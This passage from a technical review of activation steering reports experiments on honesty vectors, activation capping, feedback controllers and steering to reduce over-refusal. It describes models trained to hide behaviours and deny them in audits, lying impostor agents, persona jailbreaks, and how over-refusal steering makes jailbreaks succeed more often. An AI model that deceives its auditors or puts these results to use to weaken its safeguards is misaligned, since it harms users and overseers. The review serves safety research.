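The token-level gates also reduced repetition in long conversations. With uniform steering towards compassion, the share of four-word sequences that repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over the conversation, but it stayed stable with mirroring. The gates add almost no computing time, since they need only one extra dot product per token.

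### Does the honesty direction transfer?

Herbster and colleagues applied the same honesty vector to situations unlike those in its training data. One was *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors secretly work against the other players and have to lie to win. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with mirroring.

They attribute the change to honesty because these rules cause no measurable loss of ability. But the target rule did lower Llama's scores on MMLU and AlpacaEval, so some of the impostors' defeats may reflect worse play. The result with mirroring is more convincing, and the other players' win rate also rose on Qwen, where the target rule did little damage.

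AuditBench uses models trained to hide a particular behaviour and deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour. With the honesty vector as one of its tools, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. This test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gated rules and how much from the new training scenarios. Side effects matter less in an audit, because nobody relies on the steered model for ordinary work.

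The last test involved emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. The researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice, then steered it with the vector from the original model.

| | MASK honesty (%) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| After training on risky advice | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| Steered to target | 79.4 | 24.2 |
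| Steered by mirroring | 74.6 | 20.8 |

The original honesty direction still worked after the additional training, so a developer could extract it from a trusted version of a model and use it on later versions. But even with this steering, at least a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that one direction may not be enough for every kind of bad behaviour, and that steering one trait can disturb others. Their method needs access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have. The best layer also differs between models, so the search has to be repeated for each new model. They estimate only about a 40% chance that the method could run permanently without recalibration for each deployment.

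### Activation capping: correcting only as far as the normal range

These high strengths push a token's activations far past the values found in honest replies. Activation capping moves them only as far as the edge of the normal range. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) developed this method to keep chat models in their usual role as helpful assistants.

Researchers asked three models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged each model's activations over the replies. They subtracted this average from the average for the model's ordinary replies to get the "assistant axis". The models' activations moved away from the assistant end of this axis during some conversations, especially ones about emotional problems or the model's own nature. Replies with activations near the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

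With v as the axis, scaled to length one, and τ as the lowest value allowed, the rule is

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0)v

If the activation's component along v is below τ, the rule raises it to τ; otherwise the activation doesn't change. This is the mirror rule at a strength of one half, with the boundary at τ. In the earlier example, a floor of 2 would raise the token at 0 by 2 and the neutral token at 1.8 by only 0.2, so a false trigger near the floor changes the activation only slightly.

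Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their sample of ordinary and role-playing replies. They say the average ordinary reply also lies at about this value. If so, many ordinary replies must fall slightly below this floor, and the cap changes them too. The cap's low side effects would then depend as much on these corrections being small as on leaving other activations unchanged.

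Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. With these, the rate of harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability:

- IFEval, on following instructions
- MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- GSM8K
- EQ-Bench, on emotional intelligence

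Some settings improved scores slightly, but Lu and colleagues chose the best settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. They also checked the chosen settings on further conversations, but only as individual case studies. In one, an uncapped Llama's replies encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped model's replies identified them as signs of serious distress.

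The protection was also far from complete. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of attempts succeeding.

A floor based on one kind of text may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set on English text don't transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If the activations for ordinary replies in some language fall below the English floor, the cap will keep raising them even though the model is behaving normally.

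## Steering with feedback and a local model of the network

Researchers usually compute a steering vector once and apply it at a strength chosen in advance. A robot controller instead keeps measuring the hand's position and recalculating its command, because its Jacobian holds for only one pose and small errors add up. Several recent methods apply this approach to neural networks. Some measure the behaviour or the activation while the model runs and adjust the steering accordingly. Others also estimate how a change in each layer will affect the next.

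### Three terms of a feedback controller

A PID controller, a standard tool in industry and robotics, sets the steering strength from the error, which is the target minus the measured value. With eₜ as the error at step t, the strength is

λₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of all errors so far, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. The engineer chooses the three constants, called gains.

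Suppose steering should raise a robot arm from a height of 0 to 10. At each step, the arm's new speed is half its previous speed plus half the amount by which the steering strength exceeds 2. The 2 represents the model's own tendency to lower the arm. The height then changes by the new speed. The gains are 1, 0.2 and 1.

At the first step, the error is 10 and the terms are 10, 2 and 0. They add up to a strength of 12, which lifts the arm to 5. At the second step, the error is 5 and the terms are 5, 3 and −5, so the strength falls to 3 and the arm rises to 8.

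| Height after | Proportional only | Proportional and integral | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 steps | 8.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| 3 steps | 10.0 | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| 4 steps | 10.0 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| 6 steps | 8.0 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 10 steps | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| Eventually | 8 | 10 | 10 |

With the proportional term alone, the arm settles at 8, because the steering cancels the downward pull when the error is 2. The integral term removes this remaining error but first carries the arm well past the target. The derivative term reduces the overshoot by weakening the steering as the arm approaches the target. No fixed strength would work here, because the arm would keep rising indefinitely at a strength of 12 and would stay on the ground at 2.

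### Closed-loop steering of a robot

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried to make one such model, OpenVLA, move a robot's arm higher or faster while still completing its tasks. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and is built on the language model Llama 2.

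They first looked for units in the feed-forward layers that relate to motion. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and they worked out which words that vector makes more likely. They kept ten units associated with words such as "up" and "forward". To steer the model, they set the activity of all ten units to the same value, called the strength.

Fixed steering keeps the strength at 5, 10 or 20. The PID controller updates the strength at every step, keeping it between 0 and 20. The target height is twice the arm's starting height, and the target speed is 30 cm/s, faster than the arm ever moved without steering.

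A second controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward combines height or speed with a bonus for completing the task. This controller starts from the PID controller's output and can set a different strength for each unit, but it needs separate training for every task.

The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. It has four suites of ten tasks each. Three vary the goal, the objects or their layout, and the fourth requires longer sequences of actions. The robot attempted each task 20 times. The table averages the results over the four suites.

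| | Success, steering height (%) | Success, steering speed (%) | Average height (m) | Average speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4 | 71.4 | 0.79 | 14.2 |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 0.79 | 14.4 |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3 | 57.9 | 0.79 | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.0 | 72.5 | 0.79 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 76.1 | 0.79 | 14.2 |

Strong fixed steering ruined the robot's performance. In one attempt, the arm lifted the mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave. With feedback, the robot succeeded about as often as it did without steering, or slightly more often.

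But feedback also left the average height and speed almost unchanged. These averages include time spent reaching down or pausing to grasp, so Babu and colleagues added measures that count only fast or high movement, but these barely changed either. The measure of speed above 20 cm/s averaged 3.0 both without steering and with PID, compared with 4.2 for fixed steering at 20. The feedback controllers therefore showed good specificity but almost no efficacy on LIBERO.

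The PID controller may have steered very little. If it measures speed in metres per second and adds up errors over its 20-step horizon, a typical error of 0.16 gives a steering strength of only about 2. Fixed steering at 5 was equally harmless, so comparing feedback with fixed steering at 20 makes feedback look better than it is.

The reinforcement-learning controller averaged 76% success, a gain of almost 5 points that is probably not chance, since each average covers 800 attempts. However, its reward includes task success and it practises on the same tasks, so it may have learned to complete them better without moving any faster. When it didn't start from the PID controller's output, success in speed steering averaged 71%, the same as without steering.

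Simulated pick-and-place tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2, provide better evidence. PID raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 and the success rate from 40% to 46%. Reinforcement learning raised them to 21.4 and 49%. Fixed steering at 20 reached a speed of 25.2, but the robot succeeded only 15% of the time. Feedback changed behaviour less than strong fixed steering did, but without reducing success.

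### Feedback inside a language model

Feedback methods for language models usually measure activations, because text has no equivalent of the arm's height. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat each layer as one step. The error at a layer is the difference between the average activations for desired and undesired examples, measured after steering the earlier layers. They show that ordinary steering with this difference is proportional control, which can leave an error like the arm's missing 2 units. Their method, PID Steering, also uses the sum of the differences from all earlier layers and the change in the difference since the previous layer.

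On Llama3-8B, PID Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.8% to 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for the proportional version. MMLU fell from 65.3 to 64.5. On Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell from 4.2% to 0.5%, against 0.7% for the proportional version, and MMLU fell from 53.1 to 51.3. The differences between the two versions are small relative to the variation between runs.

PID Steering calculates its errors in advance from training examples, so every prompt receives the same correction vectors, even if it already has the desired property. In robotics this would count as open-loop control, because nothing measured during use affects the correction.

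In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) use live feedback to decide which tokens to steer. Their method, CLABS, can steer only a set share of tokens, always at the same strength. It measures how far each activation falls short of a target along the steering direction, then uses the current shortfall and a running average of recent ones to set the probability of steering. A prolonged shortfall therefore leads to more steering than a brief one.

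The running average gives old errors less and less weight, so it reduces the leftover error without removing it. Suppose half of any shift in the activation carries over to the next token, steering a token adds 1, and the target is 2 above the normal level. If the probability of steering each token is half the current shortfall, the activation settles 1 short of the target on average. Adding half the running average of the shortfall to that probability reduces the gap to 0.67. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the controller is stable for suitable gains, but only under a linear approximation of how the model responds. In their comparison of methods that steered the same share of tokens, CLABS and a simpler rule that steers the least aligned tokens changed behaviour most and preserved fluency best.

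### Predicting how a change travels

These controllers react to an error without predicting how later layers will change the correction. A layer's Jacobian, A, gives this prediction. If the layer's input changes by a small amount δ, its output changes by about Aδ, just as a robot arm's Jacobian converts joint speeds into hand speed.

Suppose an activation will end up 10 short of its target. A controller can add u₁ before a layer that triples changes in this direction, and u₂ after it, for a total shift of 3u₁ + u₂. It chooses the values that minimise

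(10 − 3u₁ − u₂)² + R(u₁² + u₂²)

where R sets the cost of intervening. If R is close to zero, the answer is about (3, 1), which reaches the target. Using only the second position would require a change of 10. If R is 10, the answer is (1.5, 0.5), which corrects half the error. This is the damped least squares that De Luca recommends for robot arms.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, solve this problem for all layers together with a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control theory. Their method, A-LQR, changes the last token's activation at each layer:

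h′ = h + (t − v·h)Kv

Here v is the feature direction, t is the target level along it, and K is a matrix that the regulator derives from the Jacobians. Without K, this would be the rule that Ogasawara and colleagues used to set traits to chosen levels. K adjusts the direction and size of the change to account for what later layers will do.

A-LQR measures v·h at every layer and token but computes K only once, from Jacobians at the average activation of the desired examples, because recomputing them for every token would be too slow. This assumes that a layer has similar Jacobians for different prompts. Skifstad and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B by comparing 50 Jacobians per layer, looking only at the directions that each one stretches most. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers it was around 0.5 for prompts about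 the same subject and lower for unrelated ones, so the local model is least reliable there. Their bound on the remaining error includes a term that grows with the square of the deviation.

### Does a smaller intervention preserve ability?

The table shows results for steering towards truthfulness. The first score is the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were true multiplied by the percentage that were informative. Live PID uses the same target as A-LQR but doesn't use Jacobians. ODESteer is another recent method that doesn't predict later layers.

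| | Llama-3-8B: truthfulness | Llama-3-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B: truthfulness | Qwen2.5-14B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B: truthfulness | Qwen2.5-32B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.2 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 78.8 | 55.3 | 82.8 |
| ODESteer | 62.4 | 59.6 | 71.6 | 78.1 | – | – |
| Live PID | 63.0 | 64.4 | 61.5 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| A-LQR | 63.6 | 65.0 | 76.3 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 75.4 |

A-LQR was the most effective method on all three models, but it lowered MMLU by about 7 points on both Qwen models. On the 14B model, ODESteer achieved most of that improvement and lowered MMLU by less than a point. Skifstad and colleagues didn't use MMLU when tuning the methods, so a lower strength might have done less damage. But A-LQR penalizes only the size of the intervention, and even a modest change can impair other abilities.

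Reducing toxicity had fewer side effects. A-LQR lowered the share of toxic continuations in Llama-3-8B from 5.1% to 0.1%, and MMLU scores stayed within about a point of their original values on every model in the main comparison.

Reaching the target activation also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. When Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR to remove refusal from Gemma-2-9B, the model stopped refusing altogether but answered only 14% of harmful requests properly. It avoided the rest without refusing. Steering every token instead of just the last one raised the figure to 77%.

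### Correcting for a moved camera

In robotics, steering can aim directly at task success. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steered world action models, which predict future camera images as well as the robot's movements. These models often fail if someone moves the camera, starts the gripper in a different place or adds noise to the image. The researchers compared activations from normal and disturbed inputs, then steered those from disturbed inputs back towards normal. Their controller, WA-LQR, works like A-LQR but in a much smaller space, because the full activations are too large.

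The table shows average success on five LIBERO tasks per disturbance, as percentages.

| | Unsteered | Fixed steering | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, moved camera | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, moved gripper | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| LingBot-VA, moved camera | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, moved gripper | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
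| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

In Cosmos-Policy, feedback helped when the camera or gripper was moved, but fixed steering worked better against image noise. Hong and colleagues suggest that noise shifts the activations so distinctly that a constant correction is enough. In LingBot-VA, normal and disturbed activations overlapped much more, and neither method clearly improved the success rate. Under image noise, fixed steering lowered it by 21 points, while the change with WA-LQR was within the margin of error. Feedback can therefore limit the harm from a poor steering direction, but it can't correct the direction.

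### Protection or restraint

Most of these controllers only limit the intervention. PID control with live feedback steers less as the error shrinks, CLABS limits the number of steered tokens, and A-LQR and WA-LQR penalise large changes. None of these rules takes into account which changes would damage other abilities. The reinforcement-learning controller for robots explicitly protects another ability by including task success in its reward, but this is only an incentive, so the controller could still give up some success for more speed.

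An optimal controller could protect other abilities more explicitly. R can be a matrix that penalizes the directions those abilities depend on more heavily, as COAST's penalty matrix was meant to do. WA-LQR penalizes all directions equally.

### OGPSA: protecting abilities during training

A method for safety training does include explicit protection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, introduced OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment) to stop this training from eroding a model's general abilities. Training changes the weights in small steps along a gradient, the direction that alters a loss fastest. OGPSA computes gradients for general abilities from a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, then removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along them. If U has perpendicular unit vectors spanning the ability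 gradients as its columns, the safety gradient g becomes

g − UUᵀg

This is readout protection in which the protected measurements are the losses on the ability examples. Sun and colleagues state that the guarantee is only first-order and local. It holds only for those losses and very small steps, so it doesn't ensure that every ability survives.

With OGPSA, the reported average gain over the original Qwen2.5-7B was 42.7%, compared with 34.0% for the same two-stage safety training without projection. On Llama3.1-8B, the gains were 33.0% and 19.7%. These averages are misleading because they combine relative changes on ten tests, so a small change to a low score can have a large effect. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the original Llama model scored 1.9%, and it scored 0.3% after standard training and 3.3% with OGPSA. That 3-point difference accounts for more than OGPSA's entire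 advantage over standard training in Llama's average.

Standard training lowered Llama's score on following instructions from 67 to 43, but with OGPSA it fell only to 58. However, Llama's score on WildChat, one of the safety tests, was 46 with OGPSA and 59 without it. With OGPSA, Qwen kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions, scoring 64 compared with 52 after standard training, and its safety scores changed little.

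The ability gradients change as the weights do, so OGPSA recomputes them regularly, much as BetaEdit recomputes its projection. In one stage of training Qwen, recomputing every 5 steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.4%, compared with 1.5% without recomputation, which was about the same as without OGPSA. The MMLU score, however, was highest without recomputation. In a test of the other training stage, OGPSA increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while training with general data mixed in took just over 4 hours.

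## Reducing excessive refusals: a test of specificity

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It may, for example, decline to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering could reduce this over-refusal without further training, but it should preserve the refusal of harmful requests, which is a very similar behaviour. Goyal and Daumé used this problem to test five steering methods. Most of them reduced over-refusal and left the refusal of plainly harmful requests largely intact, but all five made jailbreaks more successful.

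### General, control and robust specificity

General specificity means that unrelated abilities stay the same. Goyal and Daumé measured it with MMLU, GSM8K and the perplexity of replies to everyday instructions. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also persists when the inputs differ from those in the calibration set. Goyal and Daumé tested this by putting jailbreaks in front of the harmful requests.

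Robust specificity is easy to confuse with ordinary generalisation. If a vector reduces over-refusal on an unfamiliar set of harmless requests, its efficacy has generalised, but it may still change how the model treats disguised harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks and found that none had tested for robust specificity. Only two had checked closely related behaviour, one of them only in part.

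### Partial orthogonalisation

One of the five methods uses a projection to keep the two kinds of refusal apart. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, introduced it under the name partial orthogonalisation. They start with two difference-in-means vectors, each based on 128 prompts of each kind. The justified-refusal direction r runs from ordinary harmless prompts to harmful ones. The over-refusal direction f runs from ordinary harmless prompts to harmless ones that sound unsafe. With r scaled to length one, they then compute

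f′ = f − λ(r·f)r

where λ sets how much of the overlap to take out. At λ = 1, f′ is at right angles to r. Finally, they scale f′ to length one and remove it from the model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

Suppose ordinary harmless prompts have an average activation of (0, 0), harmful ones (6, 0), and harmless ones that sound unsafe (4, 3). Then r is (1, 0) and f, scaled to length one, is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 5, so it refuses both the harmful and the unsafe-sounding prompts. Removing f turns (4, 3) into (0, 0), which stops the over-refusal, but it also turns (6, 0) into (2.16, −2.88), so the model answers harmful prompts too. At λ = 1, f′ points along (0, 1). Removing that direction turns (4, 3) into (4, 0), which the model answers, and leaves (6, 0) unchanged, so the model still refuses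 harmful prompts.

Llama-2-7B behaved much like this example. The table shows the percentage of requests it answered. The unsafe-sounding requests come from the hardest part of OR-Bench.

| Direction removed | Harmful requests answered | Unsafe-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Justified refusal | 93.0 | 100.0 |
| Over-refusal | 46.1 | 100.0 |
| Over-refusal, made orthogonal | 3.1 | 65.6 |

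A lower λ makes the model more permissive. At λ = 1, Llama-2-7B wouldn't explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8 it started to help but added warnings, and at 0.6 it gave the instructions without warnings. Lower values also made models answer harmful requests more often, although the rate rose much more slowly in Llama-2-13B than in three other models. Wang and colleagues recommend about 0.8 as a compromise.

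Wang and colleagues tested five models with up to 70 billion parameters. The share of OR-Bench requests answered rose by 13 to 51 percentage points, while MMLU scores changed by less than a point. On JailbreakBench, which despite its name consisted of direct harmful requests in this test, the share answered rose by at most 2 points. The method therefore did well on general and control specificity, but they didn't test it with jailbreaks.

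### Five methods on four models

Goyal and Daumé compared partial orthogonalisation with four methods that add a vector:

- Difference in means, as described earlier.
- A linear probe, which trains a classifier to separate desired from undesired examples and steers along its weights.
- A supervised vector, which they trained directly to make the desired replies more probable.
- ReFT-r1, which combines the classifier with this kind of training.

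The four models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, all in versions trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The vectors came from 256 examples. Requests that only sound unsafe came from the PHTest dataset, harmful ones from JailbreakBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca.

Partial orthogonalisation protects justified refusals by design. To help the other four methods preserve them too, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of desired behaviour. They also chose each method's steering strength to maximise the gap between how often the model answered requests that only sound unsafe and how often it answered harmful ones.

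The robustness test combined 25 published jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests to make 2,500 prompts. Llama Guard 2 classified the replies as safe or unsafe. JailbreakBench contains only 100 harmful requests, so some of the test requests may also have been among the training examples. If so, the ordinary safety scores could be slightly too high, and the jailbreak was the only new part of some robustness prompts.

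### Safe on direct requests, weaker against jailbreaks

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. The last two columns give the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama Guard rated as safe.

| | OR-Bench answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe, direct request | Safe, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 43 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference in means | 58 | 48 | 50 | 93 | 27 |
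| Linear probe | 75 | 55 | 47 | 87 | 25 |
| Supervised vector | 22 | 47 | 48 | 98 | 36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 48 | 58 | 51 | 94 | 32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 100 | 54 | 47 | 94 | 30 |

With partial orthogonalisation, safety on direct requests fell by only 3 points, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 25 points, from 55% to 30%. The model also answered every OR-Bench request, which isn't purely a success given the doubts about whether all those requests are harmless.

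Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 5 and 30 points. (The paper's text speaks of drops of 35% to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, but these are relative to the starting value of 55%.)

| | Direct, unsteered | Direct, partial orthogonalisation | Jailbreak, unsteered | Jailbreak, partial orthogonalisation | Jailbreak, range over five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
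| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 94 | 55 | 30 | 25–36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 93 | 60 | 48 | 42–55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 96 | 92 | 83 | 77–84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 50 | 44–50 |

On three of the four models, partial orthogonalisation made responses to direct requests slightly safer but made jailbreaks more successful. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that steering had improved safety.

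The projection may still have helped. Averaged over the four models, partial orthogonalisation raised the share of answered OR-Bench requests by 35 points and lowered safety under jailbreaks by 14 points. Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 had smaller gains (21 to 28 points) and larger losses (16 to 19 points). But partial orthogonalisation also removes a direction, while the other methods add one, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this difference from that of the projection.

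With difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1, safety under jailbreaks fell by an average of 17 points with or without the added refusal examples. Extra examples can change a fixed vector's direction, but the vector still shifts every prompt equally. The examples roughly halved the supervised vector's loss of safety, but they also removed its gain on OR-Bench, which had averaged 30 points without them.

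General ability clearly fell in one case. The supervised vector lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 62 to 33 and its GSM8K score from 19 to 2, and it made the model's writing much less fluent. The other drops were at most 8 points on MMLU, and Goyal and Daumé report that none was statistically significant. But each test used only 500 questions, so it could easily have missed a loss of 4 or 5 points. Gemma's GSM8K score couldn't fall because it was zero even without steering, mostly because the model failed to put its answers in the required format.

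### Why orthogonality did not protect refusal

At λ = 1, removing f′ leaves an activation's component along r unchanged for every input, with or without a jailbreak. Unlike AlphaSteer's projection, this readout protection has no leakage at the layer where it acts. But r describes what distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in the calibration set, and the model may rely on something else to refuse a harmful request in a different form.

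Suppose a jailbreak changes the harmful prompt's activation in the earlier example from (6, 0) to (2, 4). The request now looks less like a typical harmful one but still seems suspicious, and the model refuses it because the coordinates add up to 6.

| Prompt | Before steering | After removing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (6, 0), refused | (6, 0), refused |
| Harmless but sounds unsafe | (4, 3), refused | (4, 0), answered |
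| Harmful, with jailbreak | (2, 4), refused | (2, 0), answered |

Steering leaves the disguised prompt's first coordinate at 2, as the projection guarantees. But the model was refusing this prompt mainly because of its second coordinate, which steering removed to reduce over-refusal. This problem couldn't show up in the calibration set because its harmful prompts all had a second coordinate of zero.

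Research on refusal directions makes this explanation plausible. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions estimated from different sets of refused prompts. Directions from harmful prompts were very stable: those estimated from small random samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference direction. Directions from harmless prompts that the model refused had similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the harmful ones. A larger sample of harmful prompts would therefore give almost the same r and still miss much of what produces other refusals. At a similarity of 0.4, full orthogonalisation would shorten the over-refusal vector by only about 8%.

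Protecting more directions may not be enough either. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, and that even five dimensions together don't reliably capture refusal in general contexts.

Later layers can also undo the separation. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a second refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one, but removing either direction also removed part of the other from activations in later layers. They then searched for directions that barely affect each other at any layer, a stricter condition than orthogonality. They found several, and removing more of them together weakened refusal further, so refusal seems to depend on several partly independent mechanisms.

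### Overlap, margins and weak baselines

Goyal and Daumé offer a simpler explanation. They plotted Qwen's activations in two dimensions and found that a jailbreak moves harmful requests close to harmless ones. They argue that steering the model to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it answer disguised harmful ones.

This can't be the whole mechanism for methods that add a vector, because they shift every prompt by the same amount. The overlap matters because it leaves disguised requests closer than direct ones to the point where the model stops refusing. If a direct request is 5 units from that point and a disguised one is 1 unit from it, a shift of 2 units towards answering makes the model answer only the disguised one. A model could therefore lose much of its safety margin while still refusing almost every direct request.

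*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes a shrinking safety margin, and finds that steering can weaken refusal even when its aim is harmless. In its experiments, steering most changed the first few words of a reply, where a model usually begins to refuse or comply. On this account, the control test missed the damage because it used requests that the models refused by a wide margin. Testing harmful requests that the models refuse by a smaller margin, without a jailbreak, would help to show how much of the loss comes from the narrower safety margin and how much from the unfamiliar wording.

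A weak starting point may affect how much safety a model loses through steering, but the loss can also occur without one. Unsteered Llama-3.2-3B gave unsafe replies to only 8% of the jailbreak prompts, and steering at least doubled this rate, to between 16% and 23%. The increase in percentage points was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which already gave unsafe replies to 45% of the prompts before steering.

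A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results either. Partial orthogonalisation changed MMLU by no more than 2 points on any model. Only the supervised vector on Qwen caused severe damage, and it also had the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks, at 5 points. That small loss isn't evidence of good specificity, because a model that can barely write may also be unable to give a harmful answer.

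Errors by Llama Guard could change the size of the losses, but it judged replies both with and without steering, and the drop appeared in all 20 combinations. The result is less certain for other attacks, because the 25 jailbreaks came from a single collection.

### The same test for misleading context

Goyal and Daumé also steered the same models to trust a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, a passage might say that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. The related behaviour to protect was answering correctly from memory without a passage. The robustness test supplied a distracting passage, such as one about who won in 1996.

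With partial orthogonalisation, Llama-3.1-8B followed the altered passage in 55% of cases, up from 35%. Its accuracy without a passage fell only from 49% to 46%, but with a distracting passage it fell from 46% to 24%. Qwen's accuracy with a distracting passage fell from 25% to 5%. Every method lowered this accuracy on every model, by 10 to 25 points.

This result shows that the problem extends beyond refusal and deliberate attacks. It is less surprising than the jailbreak result because the models were doing much of what they were steered to do. The training examples rewarded following the passage and never included an irrelevant one, so they didn't teach the models to tell useful passages from distracting ones.

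### Reducing over-refusal without helping jailbreaks

The clearest successes so far come from training, which can change how a model responds to different prompts instead of shifting all its activations along one direction. *FalseReject* (2025) provides training data for reducing over-refusal. In tests with 200 harmful requests and several automated attacks, models trained on this data were no more vulnerable than before.

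Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, train a model to refuse harmful requests, but give less weight to the harmful requests that most resemble harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. They also train it to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, so that it has more context than the request alone. The table shows the average over-refusal rate on three test sets and the average jailbreak success rate, both as percentages.

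| | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, trained | Jailbreak success, original | Jailbreak success, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 40.3 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 | 21.0 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 14.8 | 18.1 | 17.1 |

Only Llama clearly improved on both jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. Jailbreaks still became slightly more successful against it on three of the nine tests, including one that encodes the request in base64, where the success rate rose from 14.6% to 17.4%. Its over-refusal fell sharply on two of the three test sets but rose by a point on PHTest. Mistral became much safer but over-refused more, and Qwen hardly changed.

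Newer steering methods try to protect refusal more directly. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusts an existing steering vector to keep its intended effect while penalising any drop in the probability of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot". It also limits refusals of harmless requests. Because it measures the model's output, it can account for changes that a projection at one layer would miss, including changes in later layers. But it protects refusal only on the prompts used to adjust the vector, so new jailbreaks could still work. *OPIUM* (2026) also aims to prevent both kinds of harm, and keeps the activations for harmless tasks close to those of the unsteered model.

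A developer could also include jailbreaks in the calibration set, as AlphaSteer does when it adds refusal. Goyal and Daumé expect this to help but warn that it may not work against new kinds of attack. Xiong and colleagues similarly mixed harmful prompts into the data from which they calculated the steering vector. In preliminary tests, this vector left the model less vulnerable to attacks, including those that adapt to its replies, than a vector calculated from harmless data alone. They still recommend testing every steered configuration with automated attacks before release, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

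## Measuring the effect of steering on 67 behaviours

Most tests for side effects cover a few behaviours that researchers expect steering to disturb, so they can miss unexpected changes. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. They also tried to predict these effects without steering the model.

### How the study works

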